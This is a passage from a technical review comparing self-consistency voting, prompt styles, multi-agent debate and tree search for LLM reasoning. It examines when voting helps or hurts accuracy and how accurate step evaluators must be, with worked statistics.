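| 1 | 64.0% | 0 | 64.0% | 60.0% | 0 | 60.0% |
| 3 | 70.5% | 0.4% | 70.9% | 64.8% | 4.8% | 69.6% |
| 5 | 74.9% | 0.8% | 75.7% | 68.3% | 8.6% | 76.9% |

The correct answer always wins an outright majority more often under step-back than under CoT. But step-back's mistakes are nearly always the same, so the wrong votes add up. CoT's wrong votes are split among different answers, and by five votes this outweighs step-back's initial four-point lead. The correct answer leads its strongest rival by 0.40 under CoT and by only 0.29 under step-back, so its lead takes fewer votes to show under CoT.

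On this question the reversal is temporary. The right answer is the most common one under both prompts, so voting accuracy approaches 100% for both as the number of samples grows. With 21 samples, the same probabilities give CoT about 97% and step-back about 92%, and the gap shrinks as more samples are added.

As more samples are added, plain CoT can permanently overtake a more elaborate prompt on a question only if the elaborate prompt makes a wrong answer the most common. In Liu and colleagues' earlier example, plain CoT gives the right answer with probability 0.3 and no wrong answer with probability above 0.2. On the same question, Least-to-Most gives the right answer with probability 0.4 but one wrong answer with probability 0.5, so it is more accurate than plain CoT with one sample but almost always wrong in a large enough vote.

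Liu and colleagues speculate that elaborate prompts concentrate the wrong answers because detailed guidance pushes every chain in a similar direction, so chains that go wrong tend to reach the same wrong answer. To test this, they measured how far each prompt's wrong answers were from an even spread, where zero is perfectly even. On Llama-3-8B, CoT scored 0.0829, step-back 0.0952, and analogical prompting, in which the model first recalls and solves a similar problem, 0.1154. The bare question, with no added instruction, scored 0.0830, almost the same as CoT. On GPT-4o-mini, step-back, Least-to-Most and the bare question were within 0.0002 of each other. These results fit the explanation well for analogical prompting but provide little evidence for it with the other prompts.

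### How much plain CoT wins by

The size of CoT's advantage matters as much as its direction. From the share of questions on which the right answer was the most common, Liu and colleagues calculated the accuracy that each prompt would reach with unlimited votes. These are averages over the six benchmarks:

| Model | CoT | Best other prompt | CoT's lead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.2% | 87.6% (Least-to-Most) | 0.6 |
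| Llama-3-8B | 71.3% | 71.0% (Least-to-Most) | 0.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 83.1% | 82.1% (Least-to-Most) | 1.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.4% | 80.5% (Least-to-Most) | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 91.3% | 91.0% (bare question) | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.0% | 89.9% (bare question, Least-to-Most) | 0.1 |

CoT comes first every time, but never by more than a percentage point. This supports using the simpler prompt, which takes less work to write and less compute to run, and seems to lose no accuracy. The gap is too small to show that Least-to-Most does harm. Analogical prompting does look like a bad choice for large votes on some models, with a limit of 81.3% on Qwen2.5-7B.

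About 80% of the results for individual models and benchmarks followed this pattern. One exception was GSM8K with Llama-3-8B, where Least-to-Most led with one sample and CoT with three to ten, but step-back led from 20 samples up to 1,000. In extra tests with Qwen2.5-7B, CoT did best on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, while the bare question did best on the 2024 AIME, a hard school mathematics competition. The AIME result does not support elaborate prompts, but it does show that adding "Let's think step by step" is not always best either. Liu and colleagues found that choosing the best prompt for each question could do far better than using any single prompt, though the models were poor at making that choice.

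The study provides much less evidence about tree search. In its version of tree-of-thought, the model wrote several complete solutions and was then asked to pick the most promising. It never scored or pruned a partial solution, so the method was closer to Mirzaei's test of choosing among eight samples than to the search that Yao and colleagues ran on Game of 24. Liu and colleagues also didn't run tree-of-thought, debate or Self-Refine with very large numbers of samples, because of the cost and the length of the text. They cite earlier work to argue that these methods wouldn't have beaten voting. Their own evidence that CoT does best when many samples are voted on therefore covers only the five prompts whose answers can be sampled separately and put to a vote.

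### Debate inside a fixed window

For debate there is now a much larger comparison. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, ran five open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on GSM8K, MATH-500, commonsense questions, and MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions from many subjects. They gave each agent a fixed window of tokens to cover both what it reads and what it writes. With $n$ agents, the room left for an agent's own reasoning is

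$$g = W - q - (n-1)m - c,$$

where $W$ is the window, $q$ the length of the question, $m$ the length of one message from another agent, and $c$ a small overhead.

Suppose the window is 2,000 tokens and the question is 128, the GSM8K average. The study's budget is 320 tokens per message and 64 for overhead. A chain in a vote has no messages in its prompt, so 1,808 tokens are left for reasoning. An agent in a debate of four has three messages in its prompt, which leaves 848. That is still plenty, since half of Qwen2.5-7B's solutions on GSM8K take 264 tokens or fewer. In a debate of eight, the messages alone exceed the window, and the agent gets the study's minimum of 64 tokens, too few for most solutions.

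The researchers tried seven window sizes, from 1,200 to 6,500 tokens, and groups of two to eight, for a total of 980 settings across all the models and tasks. A vote with the same window and number of chains matched or beat debate in 93% of them. The vote was significantly better in 57% of settings and debate in 0.5%, and the rest showed no significant difference.

The shared window accounts for much of this lopsided result. For an average GSM8K question, the formula gives debaters only the 64-token minimum in 10 of the 49 combinations of window and group size, which is too few for a realistic debate. Over all 980 settings, voting averaged 69.3% and debate 55.0%. When Nguyen and colleagues used the group size that suited debate best in each window, the gap shrank to 1.6 points, with voting at 69.4% and debate at 67.8%.

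The gap also shrank as the window grew. In the smallest window it averaged 42 points, or 13.7 after removing the settings where debaters had only the minimum. In a longer test with Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the gap was below one point at 6,000 tokens and stayed within noise up to 32,000. At 32,000 tokens, voting scored 93.7% and debate 93.9%, each with its best group size, so debate no longer did worse than voting, but the extra reading brought no measurable benefit.

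They also tested more directly whether discussion helps. They held the amount of reasoning allowed fixed and checked whether reading another agent's message made an agent more accurate. On the two tasks they tried, reading the message helped Falcon3-7B and hurt Qwen2.5-7B, by 2 to 4 points in each case. If the messages contained something generally useful, both models should have gained. Mirzaei cites a related theoretical result by Choi and colleagues that when all agents in a debate update at once, their belief in the correct answer stays the same on average from round to round, so any gain would have to come from the final vote.

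### Results in favour of structure

Voting does not score highest in every matched comparison. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions and estimated each method's computing time. Agents had separate context windows, so reading did not use up their room for reasoning. With up to about 20 times the compute of one chain, the best scores were 68.7% for voting, 70.0% for debate and 71.4% for mixture-of-agents, against 64.3% for plain CoT. In a mixture-of-agents, several copies of the model write solutions, further copies read and combine them, and a last copy gives the final answer. Self-Refine scored below plain CoT here too.

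Voting levelled off at about ten samples, while mixture-of-agents was still improving at the largest size tested. Compute alone would be a hard way to explain that difference. However, a score near 70% on 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about 2.8 points. The margin on a difference is probably smaller because all the methods answered the same questions, but debate's 1.3-point lead could still be chance. The 2.7-point lead of mixture-of-agents is more convincing, although each figure is the best of several configurations and mixture-of-agents had more settings to vary than voting. Even if the scores are taken at face value, voting supplied 4.4 of the 7.1 points that mixture-of-agents gained over one chain.

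Small average differences can also hide larger effects of structure on individual questions. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate did better than voting on many questions but worse on about as many others, so its average advantage was slight.

The most serious objection to this view is that extra samples soon stop helping on some tasks. When GPT-4 attempted Game of 24, voting and the other simple strategies stopped improving almost immediately, at a low accuracy. A larger vote could not close the gap, so tree search kept its lead when Junlin Wang and colleagues accounted for the compute it used.

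Search can exceed such a limit by discarding bad first steps, while sampling more chains for a vote does not make those steps less common. The case for compute over structure is therefore strongest on questions that a single chain already gets right fairly often. The mathematics and multiple-choice benchmarks in these studies contain many such questions.

Voting isn't always the best way to use extra compute on one of these benchmarks either. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025) tested three small reasoning models on the 2024 AIME and found that voting did little to improve some of them. The test has only 30 problems, so one answer changes a score by 3.3 percentage points. The researchers also suspect that the way their program extracted answers was partly responsible for the result.

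## The view that voting often does harm on hard problems

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states the usual view of voting, which is that accuracy "improves monotonically with N", the number of samples, but improves little after about 40. On this view, extra votes may waste compute but don't lower accuracy.

Critics reply that whether voting helps depends on the question, because a vote over many chains settles on the model's most common answer even when that answer is wrong. In Mehta's example, Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes, so the correct answer is $10. A single chain got this right, but five chains then answered 10, 12, 12, 12 and 10, and the vote returned $12.

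Nobody disputes that this can happen. The disagreement is about how often it does, and whether it matters if other questions gain more.

### Bahuguna's count

Bahuguna tested two small non-reasoning models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. Each model answered every question 64 times at temperature 0.7. A question counted as harmed if voting over 64 samples gave lower expected accuracy than a single sample.

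| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Questions harmed | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| 95% interval | 49.5–63.6% | 59.1–71.7% |
| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, 64 votes | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting did harm most often on chemistry questions, which make up nearly half of the set. It harmed about two thirds of them with either model. It harmed 37% of the biology questions with Qwen and 42% with Llama, but the set has only 19 biology questions.

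Bahuguna developed the hypothesis on 47 of the questions, then publicly predicted that voting would harm at least a third of the other 151. It harmed 60.3% of them with Qwen and 65.6% with Llama, so the result is unlikely to come from picking out a striking pattern after the fact. Qwen's average didn't rise on these 151 questions (31.82% with one sample and 31.79% with 64 votes). Its overall gain came entirely from the first 47, which were easier. Llama's average on the 151 rose from 25.2% to 30.5%.

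Llama's result is the weaker evidence, because its single-sample accuracy is barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen is clearly better than chance. But both are small models tested on one benchmark, whose question writers deliberately made the wrong options plausible. Bahuguna also tried to test three reasoning models but couldn't get usable results within a small budget. The hosting service didn't offer one, and the other two often hit their output limit before answering.

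Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, found the same kind of loss with GPT-4.1 nano. On the GPQA questions that the model answered correctly only about 13% of the time, voting lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points. Some loss was bound to appear there. If a model picks the right option 13% of the time, the other three options share 87%, so at least one of them gets 29% or more, and a wrong option will win a vote over many samples.

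### How the average can rise while most questions lose

Suppose a test has ten four-option questions. A model answers six of them correctly in 10% of samples and the other four in 70%. Its single-sample accuracy is

$$\frac{6(0.10)+4(0.70)}{10}=34\%.$$

With unlimited votes, accuracy falls from 10% to zero on the six hard questions and rises from 70% to 100% on the four easy ones. Average accuracy rises from 34% to 40%, even though voting lowers accuracy on most of the questions.

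With a very large number of samples, voting accuracy equals the share of questions on which the right answer is the most common one. Voting raises average accuracy if this share is higher than the single-sample accuracy. If the share is below half, voting lowers accuracy on most questions, unless there are some the model never gets right, where accuracy can't fall. In the example, the share is 40%, which is above the single-sample accuracy of 34% but below 50%, so voting raises the average while lowering accuracy on most questions. Qwen's 36.9% is also between its single-sample accuracy, 34.2%, and 50%.

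This makes Bahuguna's count less surprising than it sounds. The vote got about 63% of the questions wrong with Qwen and 69% with Llama. The shares of harmed questions are only a little lower, at 57% and 66%, because at least one sample was right on most of the questions that the vote got wrong. Almost any model that scores well below 50% after voting will have a majority of harmed questions. The count also leaves out the size of the loss, so a question that drops from 2% to zero counts as much as one that drops by 47 points.

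Voting lowers the chance of a right answer on 60% of the same ten questions, but the harm rate, which counts right answers turned wrong, is much smaller. Suppose a program draws one chain per question and then replaces its answer with that of a very large vote. On the six hard questions, the chain is right 10% of the time and the vote makes those answers wrong, an average of 0.6 answers out of ten. On the four easy questions, the chain is wrong 30% of the time and the vote corrects those answers, an average of 1.2 out of ten. The harm rate is therefore 6% and the help rate is 12%.

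### Which number a user should care about

Average accuracy is the right measure for someone who sends a model many different questions, values every right answer equally and sees one answer to each. On the ten-question test, voting would give this person 4 right answers instead of 3.4. The average is also the right measure for someone with a single question who can't tell whether it is hard. Voting raises their chance of a right answer from 34% to 40%, and it would be odd to reject it because it does worse on six of the ten possible questions.

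But this assumes that the user's questions resemble the test. If someone answers the easy questions unaided and sends the model only the hard ones, voting would lower accuracy from 10% to zero. The benchmark average would mislead this user, because the gains come from the easy questions, which they don't send to the model.

The loss per question also matters to a user who can check answers. If each chain has a 10% chance of being right, seven separate chains have a 52% chance of including at least one right answer, whereas seven large votes would almost certainly all return the same wrong one. If 1,000 people ask a chatbot the same hard question, single chains would give about 100 of them the right answer, while voting would give it to nobody. The operator may find it easier to find and fix errors that repeat this reliably.

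### Right answers spoiled by a vote of five

*When Self-Consistency Hurts* measures help and harm rates directly, with greedy decoding as the baseline. It tests two very small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B (0.5 billion parameters) and Gemma-3-1B (1 billion), each in a standard 16-bit version and a version compressed to 4 bits per parameter, which takes less memory but is less accurate. Each vote used five samples, and each row of the table covers 200 questions.

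| Model | Benchmark | Greedy | Five votes | Helped | Harmed |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen, 16-bit | GSM8K | 39.0% | 40.5% | 12.0% | 10.5% |
| Qwen, 4-bit | GSM8K | 20.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 8.5% |
| Gemma, 16-bit | GSM8K | 37.5% | 44.5% | 11.0% | 4.0% |
| Gemma, 4-bit | GSM8K | 15.0% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen, 16-bit | MATH-500 | 18.0% | 19.5% | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen, 4-bit | MATH-500 | 12.5% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
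| Gemma, 16-bit | MATH-500 | 22.5% | 28.0% | 9.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemma, 4-bit | MATH-500 | 10.0% | 12.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% |

Over all eight rows, voting corrected 133 answers and spoiled 91, or about two spoiled for every three corrected. The average gain can hide many of these changes. In the first row, voting raised accuracy by only 1.5 points, but it changed whether the answer was right on 45 of the 200 questions.

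Voting lowered the score in only one row, for the compressed Qwen on MATH-500. It corrected 8 answers and spoiled 14, for a net loss of six answers or 3 points. McNemar's test is a standard way to check whether such a difference could be luck. It ignores the questions on which both methods were right or both wrong, and asks whether the remaining ones split more unevenly than coin flips would. With $b$ answers spoiled and $c$ corrected, the statistic is

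$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(|14-8|-1)^2}{22}\approx 1.1.$$

The test statistic would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If voting made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 8 would turn up more than a quarter of the time, so the one case of net harm could easily be due to chance.

Most of the gains are not significant by the same test either. The only exceptions are the 16-bit Gemma's gains on the two benchmarks, and neither would remain significant after correcting for eight tests. The table is good evidence that voting over five samples corrects some answers and spoils others in very small models, but it is weak evidence about the net effect in any single row.

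Part of the harm may also come from random variation in the outputs rather than from voting. Replacing each greedy answer with one random sample would also have turned some right answers into wrong ones. The study doesn't report that comparison, and it ran the sampling only once for each model and question set, so the rates of 3% to 10.5% include some ordinary variation between runs.

### Winning with two votes out of five

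Many of these votes were very close. The 16-bit Qwen gave an average of 3.8 different answers in five samples, and on 72% of questions the winning answer had at most two votes, which the study calls a thin plurality. For Gemma, the figures were 3.0 and 47%.

If five chains answer 18, 18, 24, 30 and 7, the vote returns 18 because two chains happened to agree, even though the right answer may be 24. Between 80% and 90% of the spoiled answers came from winners with no more than two votes, and in 42% to 67% of these cases the right answer was among the five samples but lost.

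The researchers conclude from this that drawing more samples isn't the obvious remedy. Whether it helps depends on which answer is the most common in the long run, and five samples are too few to determine that. In Liu and colleagues' earlier example, where the right answer has probability 0.3 and no wrong answer has more than 0.2, a very large vote is nearly always right. But a vote of five is right only about 37% of the time, so if the greedy chain had got this question right, voting would replace the right answer with a wrong one about 63% of the time. The harm here comes from using too few votes, whereas on Bahuguna's harmed questions the wrong answer is usually more probable than the right one, so more votes make things worse.

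Compressing the models to 4 bits raised the share of questions on which the winning answer had at most two votes, from 72% to 84% for Qwen and from 47% to 62% for Gemma. The one net loss from voting was also in a compressed model, which fits this pattern, though the researchers call the link an association and not an established cause.

### Did voting make Claude worse?

Most people don't use very small models, so a loss for a frontier model would be more striking. Mehta tested four larger models on 100 GSM8K problems, with one, five and 20 samples per problem. The p-values come from McNemar's test against the single sample. Each p-value is roughly the chance of a difference at least that large if voting had no effect.

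| Model | One sample | Five votes | p | Twenty votes | p |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.0% | 90.0% | 0.031 | 86.0% | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.0% | 74.3% | 0.581 | 74.3% | 0.581 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 81.0% | 86.0% | 0.388 | 83.0% | 0.804 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.0% | 99.0% | 1.000 | 98.0% | 1.000 |

Mehta concludes that voting works for GPT-5.2 and harms Claude, but Claude's drop is far from statistically significant. GPT-5.2's gain with five votes is the only one of the eight results with a p-value below 0.05, and it wouldn't be significant after correcting for eight tests.

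The 74.3% figure is also questionable, because accuracy on 100 scored problems must be a whole-number percentage. Among totals up to 100, only 35, 70 and 74 problems can give 74.3% (26, 52 and 55 right answers). At least 26 of Claude's problems would therefore have had no scored answer, but Mehta doesn't report any missing answers. In a separate count, 20 votes corrected 14 of Claude's wrong answers and spoiled 18 of its right ones, which takes 78 right answers to 74, or 74.0% of 100 problems. The two figures can't both describe the same 100 problems. If answers were missing, the comparison with 78% would be between different sets of problems.

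The single-sample scores look low as well. GPT-4 had already scored 86% with plain CoT on 100 GSM8K problems in Yao and colleagues' 2023 paper. One possible reason is that Mehta's program extracts some answers incorrectly. If a chain has no boxed answer and no phrase like "the answer is", the program looks for a number after an equals sign at the end of a line, which could be an intermediate result. Voting might then be correcting extraction errors as well as the model's reasoning, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to tell.

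Mehta attributes the drop to overthinking, in which Claude abandons answers it first had right when made to produce several chains. This is hard to reconcile with self-consistency, which samples each chain independently, so drawing more chains doesn't affect any one of them. A simpler explanation is that the first sample was right by chance on some of the 78 "easy" problems. Mehta called a problem easy if that one sample was right, and some answers that were right by chance will always be wrong on a second try. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 98 problems right both with one sample and with 20 votes, but the vote corrected two answers and made two others wrong.

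The paper mainly examines whether voting makes reasoning more faithful. Its test compares the answer the model gives without reasoning with the answer at the end of each chain. If the two differ, the chain counts as faithful, on the grounds that the reasoning must have changed the answer. But this means a chain counts as faithful even if it turns a right answer into a wrong one, and as unfaithful if it carefully works out the answer the model would have given anyway. A higher score is therefore not always better, and it is weak evidence about process faithfulness.

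Claude's score on this test went from 0.270 with one sample to 0.891 with five, then down to 0.661 with 20. Since the score is an average over independent chains, it should stay about the same however many there are. Such a large jump suggests something else differed between the runs. Missing answers could explain it, since an empty answer doesn't match a number, but that is a guess. Whatever the cause, the result is poor evidence that voting changes how Claude reasons, and the accuracy figures are too uncertain to show that voting does harm.

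### Accuracy that rises and then falls

The idea that more votes can lower average accuracy, not just accuracy on some questions, predates these studies. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, ran GPT-3.5 on several sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, which had 500 claims to fact-check, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of votes increased from 2 to 1,000.

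They attributed this to the mix of easy and hard questions. On one easy claim, GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict 67% of the time, so more votes helped. On a hard one, it was right 34% of the time and gave one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so more votes made that wrong verdict more likely to win. Average accuracy can change direction as votes are added because the majority verdict settles at different speeds on easy and hard questions.

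For questions with two possible answers, the mathematics is short. Suppose the model is right with probability $p$ (above one half) on a share $\alpha$ of the questions, and with probability $q$ (below one half) on the rest. Going from N votes to N + 2, with N odd, changes the average by an amount proportional to

$$\alpha(2p-1)\,[p(1-p)]^{M}-(1-\alpha)(1-2q)\,[q(1-q)]^{M},\qquad M=\frac{N+1}{2}.$$

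The first term is the gain on easy questions and the second is the loss on hard ones. Both shrink as N grows, but the term whose probability is closer to one half shrinks more slowly. Two of the values that Chen and colleagues used in simulations were $p=0.85$ and $q=0.4$. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the averages are:

| Votes | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
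| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 64.6% |
| 11 | 99.7% | 24.7% | 62.2% |
| 101 | about 100% | about 2% | about 51% |

After three votes, accuracy on the easy questions can rise only a little more, but accuracy on the hard ones can still fall a lot. Someone who compared one vote with three would conclude that voting helps, but if they compared one with 101, they would conclude that it does serious harm.

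A mix of easy and hard questions doesn't always produce this pattern. Bahuguna found a clear mix in GPQA Diamond, where Qwen was right at most 5% of the time or at least 95% of the time on 45 of the 198 questions. Yet its average accuracy on the 151 held-out questions stayed within about half a point from one vote to 64. Chen and colleagues suggest fitting a curve to results from a few vote counts and using it to choose the best number of votes. This worked well in their tests, but it requires known answers to questions like those the model will face.

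### The reply from defenders of voting

Defenders can accept nearly all of this and still recommend voting, because it usually does raise average accuracy. Gui and colleagues recomputed voting accuracy from stored samples, including Bahuguna's. They averaged over every possible subset of a given size, which removes the chance effect of drawing a particular subset. Going from 9 to 17 votes on GPQA Diamond still raised the average by 0.32 points for Qwen and 0.65 for Llama. The average also rose in 15 of the 16 other sets of answers for which they report this comparison. The gains are small, but accuracy shows little sign in this range of the fall that Chen and colleagues described.

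Gui and colleagues also compared nine votes with a single sample for two older models on ten tasks each, and the vote had the higher average in all 20 cases. This overstates the benefit of voting, because an output with no usable answer counts as wrong for the single sample but is left out of the vote. They also report the scores when all such outputs count as votes for one shared wrong answer, which is about the harshest rule possible. Voting still wins in 16 of the 20 cases under that rule. It loses in the other four, all with Vicuna-13B, the weaker model, which often failed to give a usable answer.

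Voting can also do less harm when a model answers more consistently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that on GPQA, an average of 89% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed with its most common answer, but only 48% of samples were right. Zhang and colleagues, who analysed the same public data, report that votes over 50 of these samples were also right 48% of the time. Voting neither helped nor hurt on average, since a single sample would usually have given the same answer. This is a weak defence of voting, because the consistency that limits the harm also limits the benefit.

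A stronger defence of voting is that in many cases where the vote is wrong, none of the samples was right. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* tested three open reasoning models on 150 competition mathematics problems, taking a vote over 16 samples each time. The vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one sample was right 87.7% of the time, so a right answer was outvoted in only about 9% of cases. In another 12% or so, none of the 16 samples was right, and a single sample would almost certainly have failed too. Bahuguna's figures of 57% and 66% therefore shouldn't be read as typical of stronger models on questions they can mostly answer.

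Replacing the vote with another method can also do harm. In the same study, the models wrote programs to solve the problems, and the programs' answer replaced the voted answer if at least five of eight programs agreed on it. This corrected 2.8 answers per 100 and changed 0.7 from right to wrong. When a less accurate model supplied the replacement answers under the same rule, more answers became wrong than were corrected.

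## Whether a model can judge its own partial steps well enough for tree search

A program that overrides a vote chooses between finished answers, whereas a tree search has to choose between partial solutions, several times per question. If the evaluator gives the only good branch a low score, a beam search drops it, and careful reasoning on the remaining branches can't bring it back.

### Surviving every round of pruning

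Suppose only one branch leads to the right answer, and it survives each pruning with probability 0.9. Its chance of surviving three levels is 0.9³, or about 73%. At 0.7 per level, this falls to 34%. Longer problems need a better evaluator, because over ten levels a survival rate of 0.9 keeps the branch in only 35% of searches. The rate would have to be about 0.97 to keep it in 73%.

Keeping more branches makes pruning less likely to discard the right one. If the evaluator ranks the right candidate first 70% of the time and second another 15%, a program that keeps two branches retains the right one 85% of the time at each level. Over three levels, that comes to 61%, compared with 34% for a program that keeps only one branch. The 61% is a little optimistic, because two branches with five next steps each produce ten candidates for the same two places.

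Keeping more branches also takes more model calls. If one call proposes five next steps and each step needs its own scoring call, a three-level search makes 18 calls when it keeps one branch, 30 when it keeps two, and 42 when it keeps three. In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Junlin Wang and colleagues varied the number of branches for GPT-4 on Game of 24. The search's first-choice solution was right in 65% of games with one branch, 77% with three and 74% with five, so going from three branches to five did not measurably improve accuracy.

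### Game of 24 with the roles swapped

The same study swapped the models in the two roles, using the 100 puzzles from the original tree-of-thought paper. The last column of this table counts a puzzle as solved if any of the final solutions is right. A user who checked the solutions with a program would get this result.

| Method | Proposer | Evaluator | First choice right | Any solution right |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
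| Tree search | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% |
| Tree search | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 68% | 72% |
| Tree search | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 30% | 38% |
| Tree search | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 25% | 35% |
| Tree search | GPT-4 | random | 0% | 4% |
| 100 chains | GPT-4 | none | 17% | 56% |
| 100 chains | GPT-3.5 | none | 4% | 46% |

When GPT-4 both proposes and judges the steps, tree search beats 100 sampled chains on both measures. In the paper's table for GPT-3.5, tree search's first choice is correct 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a vote among the chains. Tree search loses, 35% to 46%, only when a program checks all 100 chains and accepts any correct one. The paper's text nevertheless describes GPT-3.5's tree search as far behind self-consistency.

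Random pruning solved almost no games, so the search needs a real evaluator, but a weaker one worked nearly as well as GPT-4. Using GPT-3.5 to score GPT-4's steps lowered the success rate by four percentage points and cut the cost of 100 games from $159.87 to $33.53, whereas using GPT-3.5 to propose the steps lowered the success rate by 38 points. Scoring each step once instead of three times also made little difference, with 75% of games solved instead of 76%.

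Judging is probably the easier job in this game. When two numbers remain, the evaluator only has to try a handful of operations to see whether they make 24. A step in a word problem or a proof can rarely be checked so quickly, so these results may be weak evidence about tasks where judging is the hard part.

### How often the evaluator has to be right

Junlin Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 whether its finished answers were right. The last column below, calculated from their figures, is the score GPT-4 would have got by approving every answer.

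| Questions | Right answers approved | Wrong answers rejected | Overall accuracy | Approving everything |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | 99.2% | 15.6% | 93.7% | about 93% |
| CSQA (commonsense) | 98.7% | 6.0% | 90.1% | about 91% |
| MATH | 91.1% | 46.1% | 70.7% | about 55% |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 99.4% | 2.9% | 67.5% | about 67% |
| TheoremQA (college level) | 94.5% | 23.2% | 54.7% | about 44% |

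GPT-4 was 93.7% accurate at judging its own answers on GSM8K, but that doesn't show it is good enough for tree search. Its accuracy was high because most of the answers were right, and it approved about five in six of the wrong ones. MATH was the only dataset on which it rejected close to half of its mistakes. Within the three mathematics sets, its judgements were also less reliable on harder problems, where tree search would depend on them most.

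A fairer test gives the evaluator one right and one wrong solution and measures how often it scores the right one higher, so guessing would earn 50%. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) used this test on database queries and on Python programs for GSM8K problems, all written by the open model CodeLlama-13B. It compared tree search with re-ranking, in which the model writes five complete programs and the evaluator picks one.

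To find out how accurate an evaluator has to be, the researchers first built artificial ones that had access to the right answers but reversed their scores at random in a set share of cases. With evaluators that were right at most 80% of the time, tree search consistently did worse than re-ranking. At 90%, its results improved sharply and it began to beat re-ranking.

Most real evaluators fell short of 90% accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo picked the right program in about 76% of pairs for database queries and 94% for GSM8K, while GPT-3.5 did so in 64% to 72%. GPT-4 Turbo was the only model to pass 90% unaided, but the researchers didn't run searches with it because of its price.

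Running each query and showing GPT-3.5 the result raised its accuracy at judging database queries to about 90%. Tree search still scored about the same as re-ranking, with 66.0% against 67.0% on one set of database questions and 22.7% against 22.3% on a harder set, where it took 263 seconds per question instead of 18. With a perfect evaluator, search beat re-ranking on the first set by 76.2% to 71.0%. Search therefore seems to become competitive when the evaluator is about 90% accurate, but that accuracy doesn't guarantee a gain.

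The task was also easier for these evaluators than judging partial steps, because CodeLlama completed each partial program before they scored it. In a preliminary trial, Ziru Chen and colleagues found that models struggled to score the unfinished programs. Completing the programs was also the main reason the search was so slow.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine sets of questions. They measured how much more accurate a model's solutions were after they discarded the ones an evaluator rejected. The gain was smallest when a model judged its own solutions and largest when the evaluator came from a different model family. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to approve wrong solutions from themselves or other models in their family. If this carries over from finished solutions to partial steps, the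 usual form of tree-of-thought, in which one model both proposes and scores steps, is the least favourable arrangement.

### How search comes to exploit its evaluator

Tree search picks the highest-scoring candidate at every level, but a candidate can score highest because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it. The more candidates the search compares, the more chances it has to find an overrated one. A single chain doesn't have this problem because it doesn't select among candidates.

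Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, put this into a formula. They suppose that one candidate in a pool of $n$ is right, that its true quality is higher than that of the others by $\Delta$, and that the evaluator adds a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every score. Luck alone then lifts the best of the wrong candidates by roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$. The right candidate stays ahead on average only while $\Delta$ is larger than that, which gives a maximum useful pool of

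$$\hat n = 1+\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

If $\Delta$ equals $\sigma$, the limit is between two and three candidates. It rises to about eight if $\Delta$ is twice $\sigma$ and about 91 if $\Delta$ is three times $\sigma$, so a modest improvement in the evaluator allows a much wider search. In their experiments, a beam of width $k$ produces $k^2$ candidates per step, so these limits allow widths of at most 1, 2 and 9.

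The formula explains why the right step becomes harder to pick out, but it doesn't show that search is worse than no search. If the evaluator's errors are random and equally large for every candidate, the highest-scoring candidate is at least as likely to be right as one picked at random. A larger pool also usually contains more right candidates, while the formula assumes only one. Search does worse than a single sample only if the evaluator consistently overrates certain kinds of wrong step.

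Dalal and colleagues compared two evaluators on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. One was a process reward model, trained to estimate whether each step is correct. The other used perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the model's text is under its own predictions, and gave more likely text a higher score.

| Model | Single sample | Width 4, trained evaluator | Change at width 4 with perplexity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
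| Mistral-7B | 42.3% | 51.2% | −3.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2% | 65.4% | −5.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 75.1% | almost none |

The trained evaluator made search useful for all three models. But width 4 generates 16 candidates per step, while the baseline is one sample, so a vote with the same compute might have done as well. The losses with perplexity are less certain, since Llama's is only about one and a half times its standard error. The study also stopped at width 4, so it didn't test the larger widths at which the trained evaluator should begin to fail.

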